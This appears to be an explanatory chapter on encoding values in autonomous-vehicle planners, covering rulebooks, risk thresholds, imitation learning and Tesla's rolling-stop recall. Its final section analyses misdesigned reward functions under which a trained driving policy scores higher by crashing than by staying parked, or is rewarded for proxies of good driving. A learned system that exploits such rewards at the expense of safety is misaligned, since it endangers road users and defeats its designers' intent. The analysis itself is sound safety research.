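"Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks" proposes measuring collisions with people by the kinetic energy that the car transfers to their bodies. Braking then still reduces the violation when the car can't avoid hitting someone. Rulebooks contain no hard constraints, because a planner can't choose an action if every option breaks a hard constraint, and the car still has to do something.

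### Four ways past an obstacle

A developer can rank one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave them unranked. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more badly, it does better on some rule of higher priority. If $r(x)$ is how badly trajectory $x$ breaks rule $r$, and $x \preceq y$ means that $x$ is at least as good as $y$, then:

$$x \preceq y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher-priority } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

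Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. In the table, 1 marks a violation. A trajectory violates the blockage rule if the obstacle stops it, the lane-keeping rule if it crosses the lane boundary, and the clearance rule if it comes closer to the obstacle than a set distance. The path-length rule measures the trajectory's length.

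| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: gets no further than the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b: passes close, inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer |
| c: passes wide, over the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer still |
| d: passes wide, by a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Suppose that blockage ranks highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between and no priority between those two. Trajectories b, c and d all beat a because they get past the obstacle and a does not, even though b is longer than a, and c and d leave the lane. Trajectory c beats d because it is shorter and they are otherwise equal. The ranking does not decide between b and either c or d, because b comes too close to the obstacle, c and d leave the lane, and neither of those rules has priority over the other.

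Censi and colleagues regard this gap as a strength, since it leaves the planner free wherever the developers have no preference. Developers who do have one can add a priority:

| Priorities, highest first | Trajectories, best first |
|---|---|
| Blockage, lane keeping, clearance, path length | b, c, d, a |
| Blockage, clearance, lane keeping, path length | c, d, b, a |

If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the car stays in its lane and passes close to the obstacle, but if clearance ranks higher, it crosses the lane boundary to leave more room. The better order presumably depends on the obstacle, since most people would mind a car passing close to a cyclist more than one passing close to a parked car.

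### Adding detail without reversing earlier choices

Many people may work on a large rulebook, and a late addition could undo what someone decided earlier. Censi and colleagues describe three ways of refining a rulebook and prove that none of them reverses an existing preference. Priority refinement adds a priority between two unranked rules, as in the table above. Rule aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one, for example as a weighted sum. Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others, where it can only break ties.

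A new rule ranked higher can have a larger effect. If a city ranked a new ban on entering cycle lanes above blockage, and trajectories c and d both used a cycle lane, then staying behind the obstacle would become preferable to both.

Developers can use these operations to specialise a shared base rulebook for each state or country. The base holds the rules that apply everywhere, and each region adds its own rules and priorities. Censi and colleagues give the side of the road as an example of a regional rule, but it fits their operations awkwardly. A rule about driving on the left should rank above passenger comfort, and the guarantee covers new rules only when they are added at the bottom. The base would therefore need a general rule about keeping to the correct side, already ranked in its proper place, for each region to fill in. Otherwise someone has to check which of the base's preferences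 the regional version has reversed.

At the time, nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules for Level 4 driving in a limited domain. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in about a dozen ranked groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion. They thought national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the rules and priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate, leaving the rest to each manufacturer.

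### One planner, different rulebooks

Censi and colleagues then gave different rulebooks to the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. In one experiment they made the planner believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, both approaching at 1 m/s. One was in the car's lane, driving against the traffic, and the other was in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h), and the researchers limited its braking to 3.5 m/s². At that rate it needed almost 13 m to stop, so it was bound to hit something. The collision rule measured the car's expected speed at impact.

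When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave the car more distance to brake. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two, giving higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault than to avoiding those caused by someone else. With this change, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being at fault. In their view, this ranking captures the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The ranking determines which crash the car chooses, but it doesn't morally justify choosing the harder one because someone else caused it.

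In their overtaking experiment, the car passed a stationary vehicle, and they measured clearance by how far the gap fell short of the desired distance. The results matched the table. The car crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked first, and it stayed in its lane but passed too close when lane keeping ranked first.

In another experiment, a stationary vehicle kept the car from changing lanes early enough before a turn. One rule penalized changing lanes close to the junction, and another penalized turning sharply. The two rules had equal rank, so the researchers combined them into a weighted sum, and the planner chose a different path when they changed the weight. A rulebook can therefore still contain weights, but only between rules that its designers consider equally important.

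### Strict priority or a weighted sum

If every rule has its own place in the order, the planner compares trajectories lexicographically, the way a dictionary orders words. It checks the top rule first and moves to the next only if there is a tie. A weighted sum, such as Gerdes and Thornton's cost function, instead converts all violations into the same units and adds them up.

With the weights in the earlier example, the car crossed the line if it expected to wait behind the stopped van for more than a minute. Strict priority between the lane rule and delay can't produce that behaviour. The car waits for as long as the van stays if the lane rule ranks higher, and crosses to save even a single second if delay does.

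Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario, people easily misinterpret them, and the quantities often have to be rescaled first. A weighted sum also rules out some reasonable compromises. Suppose one trajectory has violation scores of 0 on one rule and 10 on another, a second has 10 and 0, and a third has 6 on both. No choice of weights makes the third trajectory the best, because the trajectory that breaks only the less heavily weighted rule always has a lower total.

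The moral objection to weights is that enough small benefits can outweigh a serious harm. Over a long trip, a passenger's comfort could in principle add up to more than a pedestrian's safety. Strict priority prevents this, which makes it attractive to anyone who believes that no gain can override certain rights, a view that Gabriel suggests is part of some moral theories.

### An hour's delay for a little less risk

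Strict priority can lead to absurd choices too. Suppose a car can take two routes to the airport, and one takes an hour longer but lowers the chance of a collision by one in a billion. If collision risk is the top rule, the car takes the longer route, and it would do so even if the delay were a day. Halder and colleagues make the same objection with numbers. If a trajectory's costs are listed in order of priority, [3.005, 100] beats [3.006, 2], although the difference on the top rule is negligible. Exact ties are rare on a continuous scale, so the rules below the top one hardly ever affect the choice.

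A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead never weighs the whole hour's delay in a single decision. But it could still lose the hour gradually, by slowing down a little wherever that makes a collision slightly less likely.

The car has to choose between the trips before it knows how they will end, so it doesn't help to defend the 2019 rulebooks by saying that their rules score outcomes rather than risks. On that reading, if both trips end without a collision, they tie at zero and the shorter one wins. Wongpiromsarn (2026), who helped to develop the original method, acknowledges in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* that it can only judge behaviour afterwards.

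Halder and colleagues deal with the problem by sorting violations into intervals and treating everything within an interval as equal. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h might then count the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while 10 km/h would fall into a worse interval. In their example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle, and avoiding collisions ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in the lane. After sorting, each trajectory has a small whole number for each rule, and the planner combines them into one score:

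$$s = 32\,c_{\text{collision}} + 4\,c_{\text{progress}} + c_{\text{lane}}$$

The penalties for collision, poor progress and leaving the lane have weights of 32, 4 and 1. Overtaking and returning to the lane has penalties of 0, 1 and 1, for a weighted total of 5. Staying in the lane but making little progress has penalties of 0, 5 and 0, for a total of 20, and colliding has penalties of 1, 4 and 0, for a total of 48. This weighted sum always agrees with strict priority, because the weighted progress and lane penalties can never add up to 32. When violations have a limited number of levels, suitable weights can reproduce a strict order exactly.

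The intervals make absurd choices rarer but don't eliminate them. If 3.005 and 3.006 fall on opposite sides of a boundary, the difference between them still overrides every lower-ranked rule.

Combining the costs also saves time. Halder and colleagues tested a planner with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. It took an average of 0.38 seconds to find a trajectory, while a version that optimised one rule after another took 4.9 seconds. The rule-by-rule version found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, and the solutions it did find were of nearly the same quality as the faster planner's. At a simulated junction, the faster planner moved the car aside for an ambulance, returned it to its lane and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in. But 0.38 seconds is slow for driving, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 5 m in that time. Halder and colleagues intend the planner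 for situations where no trajectory satisfies every rule, and they want a human operator or another system to approve its choice before the car acts on it.

### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Wongpiromsarn's solution is to give each rule a threshold. The developer first chooses a risk measure $\rho$, which turns the range of violations that might follow from a trajectory $\tau$ into one number. This could be the average or the worst case, for instance. The developer then sets the highest acceptable risk, $\gamma$, and only the excess counts as a violation:

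$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\big(\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\; 0\big)$$

If both routes to the airport are below the threshold for collision risk, they tie, and the car takes the shorter one. The developer can also use a threshold to restore the one-minute wait behind the van, by ranking delay above the lane rule but counting only delay beyond 60 seconds. If no route is below the collision threshold, however, strict priority applies again, and the car spends the extra hour for even the smallest reduction in risk.

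Wongpiromsarn works through an example in which a car travelling at 15 m/s is 25 m from a group of pedestrians on the pavement. Someone might step into the road by accident, or might cross on purpose if the car slows down, thinking it is giving way. The collision rule measures the square of the car's speed at impact.

| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Violation if so | Average violation |
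|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Keep going, but move 1 m out of the lane | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently would make an impact less severe but ten times as likely. It is therefore worse than keeping the same speed if the developer measures risk by average harm, but better if the developer measures it by the worst case.

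In this rulebook, collisions rank above lane keeping, which ranks above both traffic flow and comfort. If the developer tolerates no collision risk and no departure from the lane, the car brakes hard to a stop because people are walking on the pavement. If the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of collision, the car keeps going. If the developer sets a stricter limit on collisions but lets the car leave the lane by up to 1 m, it moves over. Slowing gently can also be the best choice, for example if the developer uses the worst case with a threshold of 200 and doesn't tolerate leaving the lane. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best in general.

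The numbers are only illustrative. A car that accepted a 0.1% chance of collision and passed a hundred such groups a day would hit someone about every ten days. But any threshold above zero requires somebody to decide what chance of hitting a pedestrian is acceptable. A weighted sum requires the same decision, though it is harder to see in the weights. Wongpiromsarn sees an explicit threshold as a way to explain a car's choices to regulators.

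### Applying a rulebook in real time

A planner has to apply these priorities many times a second. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes an algorithm that divides the possible trajectories into regions and discards the regions that can't contain the best one. Once the algorithm finds trajectories below the threshold for one rule, it can use the remaining time on lower-priority rules.

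She tested it on a simulated motorway merge between two other cars. The rules, in order of priority, were to avoid collisions, not to make the driver behind brake hard, to keep a three-second gap, and to drive comfortably. The simulation included 200 possible responses from the other drivers, who sometimes reacted late or not at all. For the top three rules, risk meant the average violation across the worst 5% or 10% of these responses. The initial trajectory made the driver behind brake harder than the threshold allowed. Within 22 milliseconds, the algorithm found a trajectory that satisfied the top three rules and violated only comfort. The gap threshold was generous, though, since it allowed an average shortfall of two seconds in the worst cases.

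The calculation took about 50 milliseconds, fast enough to plan 20 times a second, but this excludes the time spent on the algorithm's roughly 370 risk evaluations. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network usually replaces the simulation, and that her guarantees don't yet account for the network's errors.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, give up strict priority for faster computation. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Their planner sorts its rules into four tiers (safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency) and multiplies the square of each tier's violation by 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1 respectively. The car therefore tends to break lower-priority rules first, but a large enough gain in comfort can still outweigh a small violation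 of a safety rule. Because violations are squared, one that is a thousandth of the size carries only a millionth of the penalty. This keeps the car from sacrificing everything else for a trivial gain in safety, but the car doesn't always satisfy its safety rules exactly.

They tested the planner in simulation on 150 scenarios recorded by Waymo. Its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for a replay of the recorded human driving and just under 92% for two simpler planners. With equal weights for all four tiers, the shortfall against the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising every weight to 100 million widened it slightly more, so the benefit came from the ranking and not from heavy penalties. However, compliance was 2 to 3 points below the human replay on speed limits and on staying on the drivable surface, mostly in the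 hardest scenarios.

Planning usually took 28 milliseconds, but the slowest case took 5.74 seconds. With a 90-millisecond limit on the solver, the maximum fell to 104 milliseconds, and in about 12% of cases the car had to use the best trajectory found by then. The planner also records how far it relaxes each rule at every step, so an engineer can check its compromises. It relaxed the rule about following the route on about 17% of steps and the collision rule on 2.5%. The simulation gave it perfect knowledge of its surroundings, which no real car has. Twelve of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, had no counterpart in the planner. Hajieghrary and colleagues caution that good scores on these may only mean that the rules rarely applied, or that the car met them by accident.

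## Learning to drive by copying people

Censi and colleagues thought a car might need roughly 200 rules, one of them about not scaring farm animals. In a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, showed a Tesla waiting for chickens to cross a road, including one that lagged behind. He said this behaviour had emerged from training on a lot of data, and that trying to write code for what a bird wants to do would be "torture". Such training usually starts with imitation learning, which means copying recorded human driving.

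### From recordings to a policy

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, give the general form of the method, which has four steps:

1. Developers record people driving and divide the recordings into moments. Each moment pairs an observation $o_i$, such as the camera images and the car's speed, with a target $y_i$, which is what the driver did next.
2. The network takes in $o_i$ and produces its own action or trajectory, $\pi_\theta(o_i)$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers.
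3. A loss function $L$ measures how far this output is from the target.
4. An algorithm changes $\theta$ slightly to reduce the average loss over all $N$ moments, and the cycle repeats.

The training therefore looks for:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Suppose a driver passes a cyclist with a gap of 1.5 m, and the network's trajectory leaves 1.1 m. If the loss is the square of the difference, it is 0.16, and training moves the network towards a wider gap. If the driver leaves only 0.7 m, the loss is still 0.16, but training moves the network closer to the cyclist. The loss measures only how far the network's trajectory is from the driver's, not whether either is safe.

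Neural networks have steered vehicles since the late 1980s. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a small network that drove a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It took in a coarse camera image and readings from a laser range finder, and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the correct direction. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace. Training took half an hour, while his colleagues had spent many months programming a system of similar ability by hand.

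A later version, described in Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned to match a person's steering while they drove the van at about 4 mph for five minutes. The network could then drive at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on. It learned to use painted lines on roads that had them and the edges of the road on those that didn't, though Pomerleau had not programmed it to look for either.

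Yang and colleagues describe how early networks turned camera pixels directly into steering, later ones output a whole trajectory, and recent models also draw on training with images and language. The recent models still rely largely on imitation, though developers increasingly then refine them with scores or comparisons. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla switched its city driving to an end-to-end network during 2024 and completed the change at the end of September. ALVINN's second version received 960 pixels at a time, while Elluswamy roughly estimates that a modern car's network has to reduce about two billion tokens (small units of data) to the next steering and acceleration.

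Basic road-following still takes little data. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) reports that about seven minutes of manual driving in a simulator produced a policy that followed the road, although one run in ten ended in a collision. The failures clustered in situations with few training examples.

### Small errors that grow

During training, the network's steering mistakes don't affect the next camera image, because the recording shows the view from where the human driver went. On the road, the network's own steering determines the next image. Yang and colleagues give the example of a car that drifts slightly from the centre of its lane and, as the error builds up, eventually leaves the road.

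Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Suppose that a network makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, measured on the human driver's recordings, and that a trip has $T$ steps. If mistakes didn't affect what came next, the network would make about $\epsilon T$ of them. But one mistake can take the car into a situation that no driver in the recordings was ever in, and the network may then go on making mistakes until the end of the trip. Adding up the steps that each first mistake could spoil gives:

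$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \epsilon T^2$$

If a network makes ten decisions a second and errs once in 10,000 decisions, a one-minute drive has 600 steps. The simple estimate is 0.06 mistakes, while the upper limit $\epsilon T^2$ is 36. For a ten-minute drive the limit is 3,600, which is a hundred times as high for a trip ten times as long. This is the worst case, and a car that usually drifts back to the middle of its lane will make far fewer mistakes.

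Pomerleau noticed that good drivers rarely stray from the middle of the road, so they give the network few examples of how to return to it. He solved this by shifting each camera image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 cm, and correcting the steering to match. This let the network learn to recover from mistakes the driver hadn't made.

Ross and colleagues propose a more general remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The network drives, an expert labels each situation it gets into with the correct action, and the developers add these examples to the training data and retrain the network. After enough rounds, the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the trip, provided that a good driver could recover from each mistake within a few steps. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, where leaving the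 track hurts nobody. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that, with a real car, it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a half-trained network would reach.

### Copying the path without the reason

A network can match a driver's path closely while relying on the wrong cues. De Haan and colleagues imagine two networks trained on the same recordings. The first network's input shows the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's braking well, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. On the road it never brakes, because the light only comes on after it has braked. The second has had to learn to brake for whatever the driver was responding to, such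 as a pedestrian.

They found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by other researchers, who trained networks to drive in a simulation based on the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than one that didn't. But when the two networks drove, the one that received the path covered only about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had nearly twice as many collisions, though these figures varied widely. A driver's last action is usually a good guide to the next one, so the network could do well on the recordings by continuing whatever the car was already doing.

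Pomerleau guarded against a simple version of this in 1989. One of ALVINN's inputs indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one of its outputs had to indicate the same for the current image. Because this rarely changes between images, the network could have copied the input to the output without looking at the road. To prevent this, he gave that input random values early in training.

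Leaving out the history isn't a general solution, because a car at a stop sign has to remember who got there first, as Elluswamy (2026) noted in a February talk. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the subset that reflects the real causes. They do this either by letting different versions of the network act and scoring the results, or by asking an expert about cases where the versions disagree. This worked on simple control tasks and video games. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still describes the problem as an ongoing hazard of imitation learning, giving the example of a driving policy that learns from the speed reading that a stopped car stays stopped. Each such case has so far needed its own fix or, as in DAgger, laborious questioning of an expert.

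This matters for value alignment because a value should carry over to situations that nobody recorded. A driver who slows down near a school because children might run out will also slow down near a playground, but a network that has learned to slow down for a particular type of sign may not. Elluswamy gives the example of a network that wrongly treats shaking tree branches as the reason to brake. Tesla mainly addresses this problem by collecting more data, especially from rare situations, which helps when the extra recordings separate the true cause from the things that usually occur with it.

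### Good manners and bad habits

In October 2025 Elluswamy described driving as full of "mini-trolley problems", small value conflicts that are hard to settle in code. His example was a large puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on whether another car is coming and how far ahead the road is visible. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his conclusion that robots that learn from human examples pick up values "aligned with what humans value".

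The puddle example supports half of this claim. People do make such judgements well, mostly without being able to state the rule they follow, and a network can learn them from examples. But the same recordings show people speeding, following too closely and turning where a sign forbids it, and nothing in the loss function marks this behaviour as wrong. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, warned that a system which learns from people may learn how they behave instead of what they believe. A driver might push another car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and most people would understand why but would not want a machine to learn from it.

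Training on large amounts of data removes some human faults. If one driver in a thousand swerves because of a sneeze, the other 999 outweigh the error. But an offence that most drivers commit doesn't average out, so the network learns to commit it too.

### The rolling stop, written and learned

Tesla's cars have rolled through stop signs under both a written rule and a learned policy. The company introduced the rule on October 20, 2020, in an update for a limited group of owners who were testing Full Self-Driving. Its filing for NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes how a car could pass an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, without stopping. Seven conditions had to hold:

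1. The function was on in the car's settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It could see well enough on the approach.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The rule let the car disregard the stop sign when little seemed to be at stake, which is roughly how Gerdes and Thornton treated the lane line.

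Tesla discussed the function and its operating limits with NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided on January 20 to recall 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, but accepted that entering an intersection without stopping could make a collision more likely. A software update turned the function off. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, gave the version number to look for and described the function as a safety defect, although the software had worked as its developers intended.

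In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, streamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car with version 12 of the software. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk saying that the previous version had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for controlling the car and the new one had basically none. A network trained on video had replaced that code, and the software had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one intersection the car slowed down, drove over the painted stop marking and continued.

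Elluswamy, who was in the car, said that according to Tesla's data only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. The figure must depend on what counts as stopping, as the Munich group's three-second test showed, but a network trained to imitate drivers would have a problem even if the figure were much higher. If 199 out of 200 drivers roll through at 5 mph and one stops, a network that minimises the squared error in speed will learn the average, 4.975 mph. A network that assigns probabilities to actions will give stopping a probability of 0.5%. A developer would have to count each full stop 199 times to make stops half of the training data.

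Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. A programmer can write that rule in one line, but the developers had to train the system to follow it even though most of their driving data showed people doing otherwise.

| | Written rule | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Finding it | The conditions and the speed limit are there to read in the software | Someone has to watch the car at stop signs, or measure what drivers in the data do |
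| Changing it | Tesla disabled one function | Tesla trained the network towards full stops, and only further driving could show how well this worked |
| Answering for it | Tesla acknowledged the rule as its own design and recalled the cars | No one wrote the behaviour, but Tesla chose the data and the training |

The extra training was evidently not yet reliable, since the car rolled past a stop marking during the same demonstration. It could also go wrong less visibly. Drivers who stop fully may do so mostly when cross traffic or a police car is nearby, and a network trained on them could learn to respond to those instead of the stop sign. Goodall objected to neural networks because engineers who don't know why a vehicle did something can't make sure it won't happen again. Elluswamy replies that engineers can have the network output other things besides its actions, such as the traffic lights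 and road edges it has detected or an explanation in words, and use these to trace an error. These outputs would help show whether the car had detected the stop sign, but it is less clear that they would show why it treated 5 mph as slow enough.

Once Tesla knew that almost nobody in its recordings stopped, leaving the data as it was would have been as much a decision as writing the seven conditions. It would therefore be a weak defence to say that the learned version merely reflects how the public drives. But an outsider would find that decision harder to prove. In 2022 NHTSA could discuss a specific speed and list of conditions with Tesla, while its later inquiry into Teslas that ran red lights concerns software that contains far less an investigator can read.

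### Choosing whom to copy

The most direct way to keep a network from learning bad driving is to leave bad driving out of its training data. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk in which Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, explains why the network should drive better than the average person: "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Staff, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded videos of human driving. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

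That instruction sets target values, just as a rulebook does. Passengers rate Uber drivers but cyclists and pedestrians don't, so the standard favours a smooth and prompt ride. The instruction also leaves the graders to decide whether a five-star driver stops completely at an empty intersection.

InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore 'No Turn On Red' Signs* summarises a 2024 investigation for which Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla workers who labelled video. Some said they were told to ignore signs that ban U-turns or right turns on red, so that the system would not learn to follow them. One former worker quoted by Quartz called this "a driver-first mentality" and thought the aim was to make the car drive like a human. These are workers' accounts, not a published policy. If they are accurate, somebody at Tesla decided that the cars should not learn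 to obey certain traffic signs, and that decision was trained into the cars without becoming an explicit rule that a regulator could ask to see.

Developers now select data mostly because they have too much of it. Elluswamy said in February 2026 that Tesla's fleet can generate 500 years of driving every day. Most of it is uneventful, so instead of collecting it all, Tesla looks for interesting moments, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing the road. *PAD* (2026) describes rarity, coverage and difficulty as the usual criteria for choosing examples, but argues that these can't establish how an example will affect the policy trained on it.

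*AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in a driving competition, describes in detail how its developers chose training clips. They started with about 2,000 clips and added 1,400 from a collection by the chip company NVIDIA. They chose clips that showed situations scarce in the first set, resembled cases where the trained network had failed, or differed most from what they already had. A model that can describe images helped them find similar scenes. These criteria concern the situation rather than how well the person drove. Values affect the selection mainly through the test used to decide which drives count as failures.

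Selecting rare events for training can improve how a car handles a skidding lorry or a fallen cyclist, but it won't remove an offence that people commit every day, such as speeding. The Next Web (2026) reports a Reuters investigation in which at least five Tesla data labellers said they routinely saw clips of cars exceeding the speed limit with Full Self-Driving on. They said engineers and managers treated this as a low priority and gave more attention to unusual road layouts and rare lighting. Labellers at Tesla's Utah office also mark incidents as good or bad, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, so the company has a way to discourage speeding.

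Strict selection leaves few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because the best drivers seldom drift out of their lane, misjudge a gap or brake too late. A developer who removes every clip containing a mistake also removes what the driver did next, which may have been exactly right. Pomerleau could create the missing examples by shifting his images sideways, because the correct response to being a metre off course on an empty road is easy to calculate, but this is not so simple for a car that has already pulled out in front of a cyclist.

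## Learning from scores and from comparisons

A policy that only copies recordings rarely sees a mistake, and its loss function doesn't distinguish good driving from bad. Reinforcement learning addresses both problems. The car drives, usually in a simulator where a crash hurts nobody, and a reward function gives or takes points for what happens. The total for one drive is its return:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

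Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is what the car does, and $s_{t+1}$ is the situation that follows. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

Suppose a car earns 1 point for every metre along its route and loses 50 for hitting the kerb. An untrained network steers almost at random and soon hits the kerb. In some runs it steers away and collects more points, so the algorithm makes that steering more likely in similar situations, and the cycle repeats for millions of steps. The car gets into many bad positions during training, so nobody has to demonstrate how to recover from them.

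Anyone can read a reward function, as they can Gerdes and Thornton's cost function, which is the same kind of formula with the sign reversed. But training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, which may not be what the person who wrote the formula intended.

### Points for the look of good driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. These included every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus some from respected driving venues. They tried to establish every detail for ten of the papers, mostly by writing to the authors, because only one of the ten described its problem fully.

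Of the 19, 13 clearly rewarded proxies for good driving. They gave points for staying near the middle of the lane, steering straight or overtaking, or took points away for changing lanes. One penalised having the turn signal on. These added rewards and penalties, called reward shaping, can speed up training, since a car that gets points only on arrival may never arrive by chance. But penalising a car for every lane change discourages it from moving over for a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One team that trained a car in a racing game to stay near the middle of the track acknowledged that this kept it from learning the best racing line.

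Knox and colleagues distinguish proxies from outcomes that people care about. Staying in the middle of the lane is a proxy, because nobody cares about it for its own sake. Fuel cost can conflict with safety too, because a car sometimes has to accelerate to avoid a collision. But people do care about fuel cost, and with the right weight it would almost never outweigh a crash.

Real goals can also be hard to express. A natural measure of progress is the share of the route that the car completes. By this measure, a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

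All eight teams that described how they designed their reward functions used trial and error, adjusting the formula until the car drove acceptably. This probably catches blatant faults, but it fits the weights to one simulator and one training algorithm. A developer who stops when the driving looks right may also never work out how much risk the weights allow.

### The crash rate inside a penalty

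The crash penalty determines how often a car can crash and still score higher by driving than by staying parked. Suppose a car gets 1 point per kilometre, loses 100 points for a crash, and scores 0 if it stays parked. If it crashes once every $D$ kilometres, it scores $D - 100$ over that distance, so driving and parking score the same at one crash per 100 km. A car that crashes less often scores higher by driving, even if it is dangerous by human standards. If the developer wants driving to score higher than parking only below one crash per 500,000 km, the penalty has to be 500,000 points.

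Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to whole trips. They compare a parked car with a gamble between a trip that succeeds, with probability $p$, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway. The gamble and the parked car are equally good when:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

On a 10 km trip, success scores 10 and a crash halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95. Solving for $p$ gives about 0.905, or 9.5 successful trips for every crash. The successful trips cover 95 km and the crashed trip adds 5 km, so the total is again 100 km per crash.

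The result changes if the formula also penalises the car for not setting off, as many do to keep it moving. With a penalty of 50 points for staying parked, driving scores better as long as the car crashes no more than once every 12.5 km. With a penalty above 95 points, driving scores better even if the car is certain to crash halfway. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the same flaw for a car that meets an obstacle. If the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a collision, the car scores better by driving into the obstacle.

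Knox and colleagues could apply this kind of test to nine of the ten reward functions they studied closely. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a trip that ended in a crash than to staying parked. One of those seven gave a car travelling at 5 m/s about 5 points every tenth of a second and deducted 10 for a collision, so about a fifth of a second of driving at that speed offset the penalty for a crash.

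They then compared all nine with rough estimates of how often people have crashes that the police record. Even the strictest would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from the racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The calculations also assume certain trip lengths and speeds, but errors in those assumptions are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

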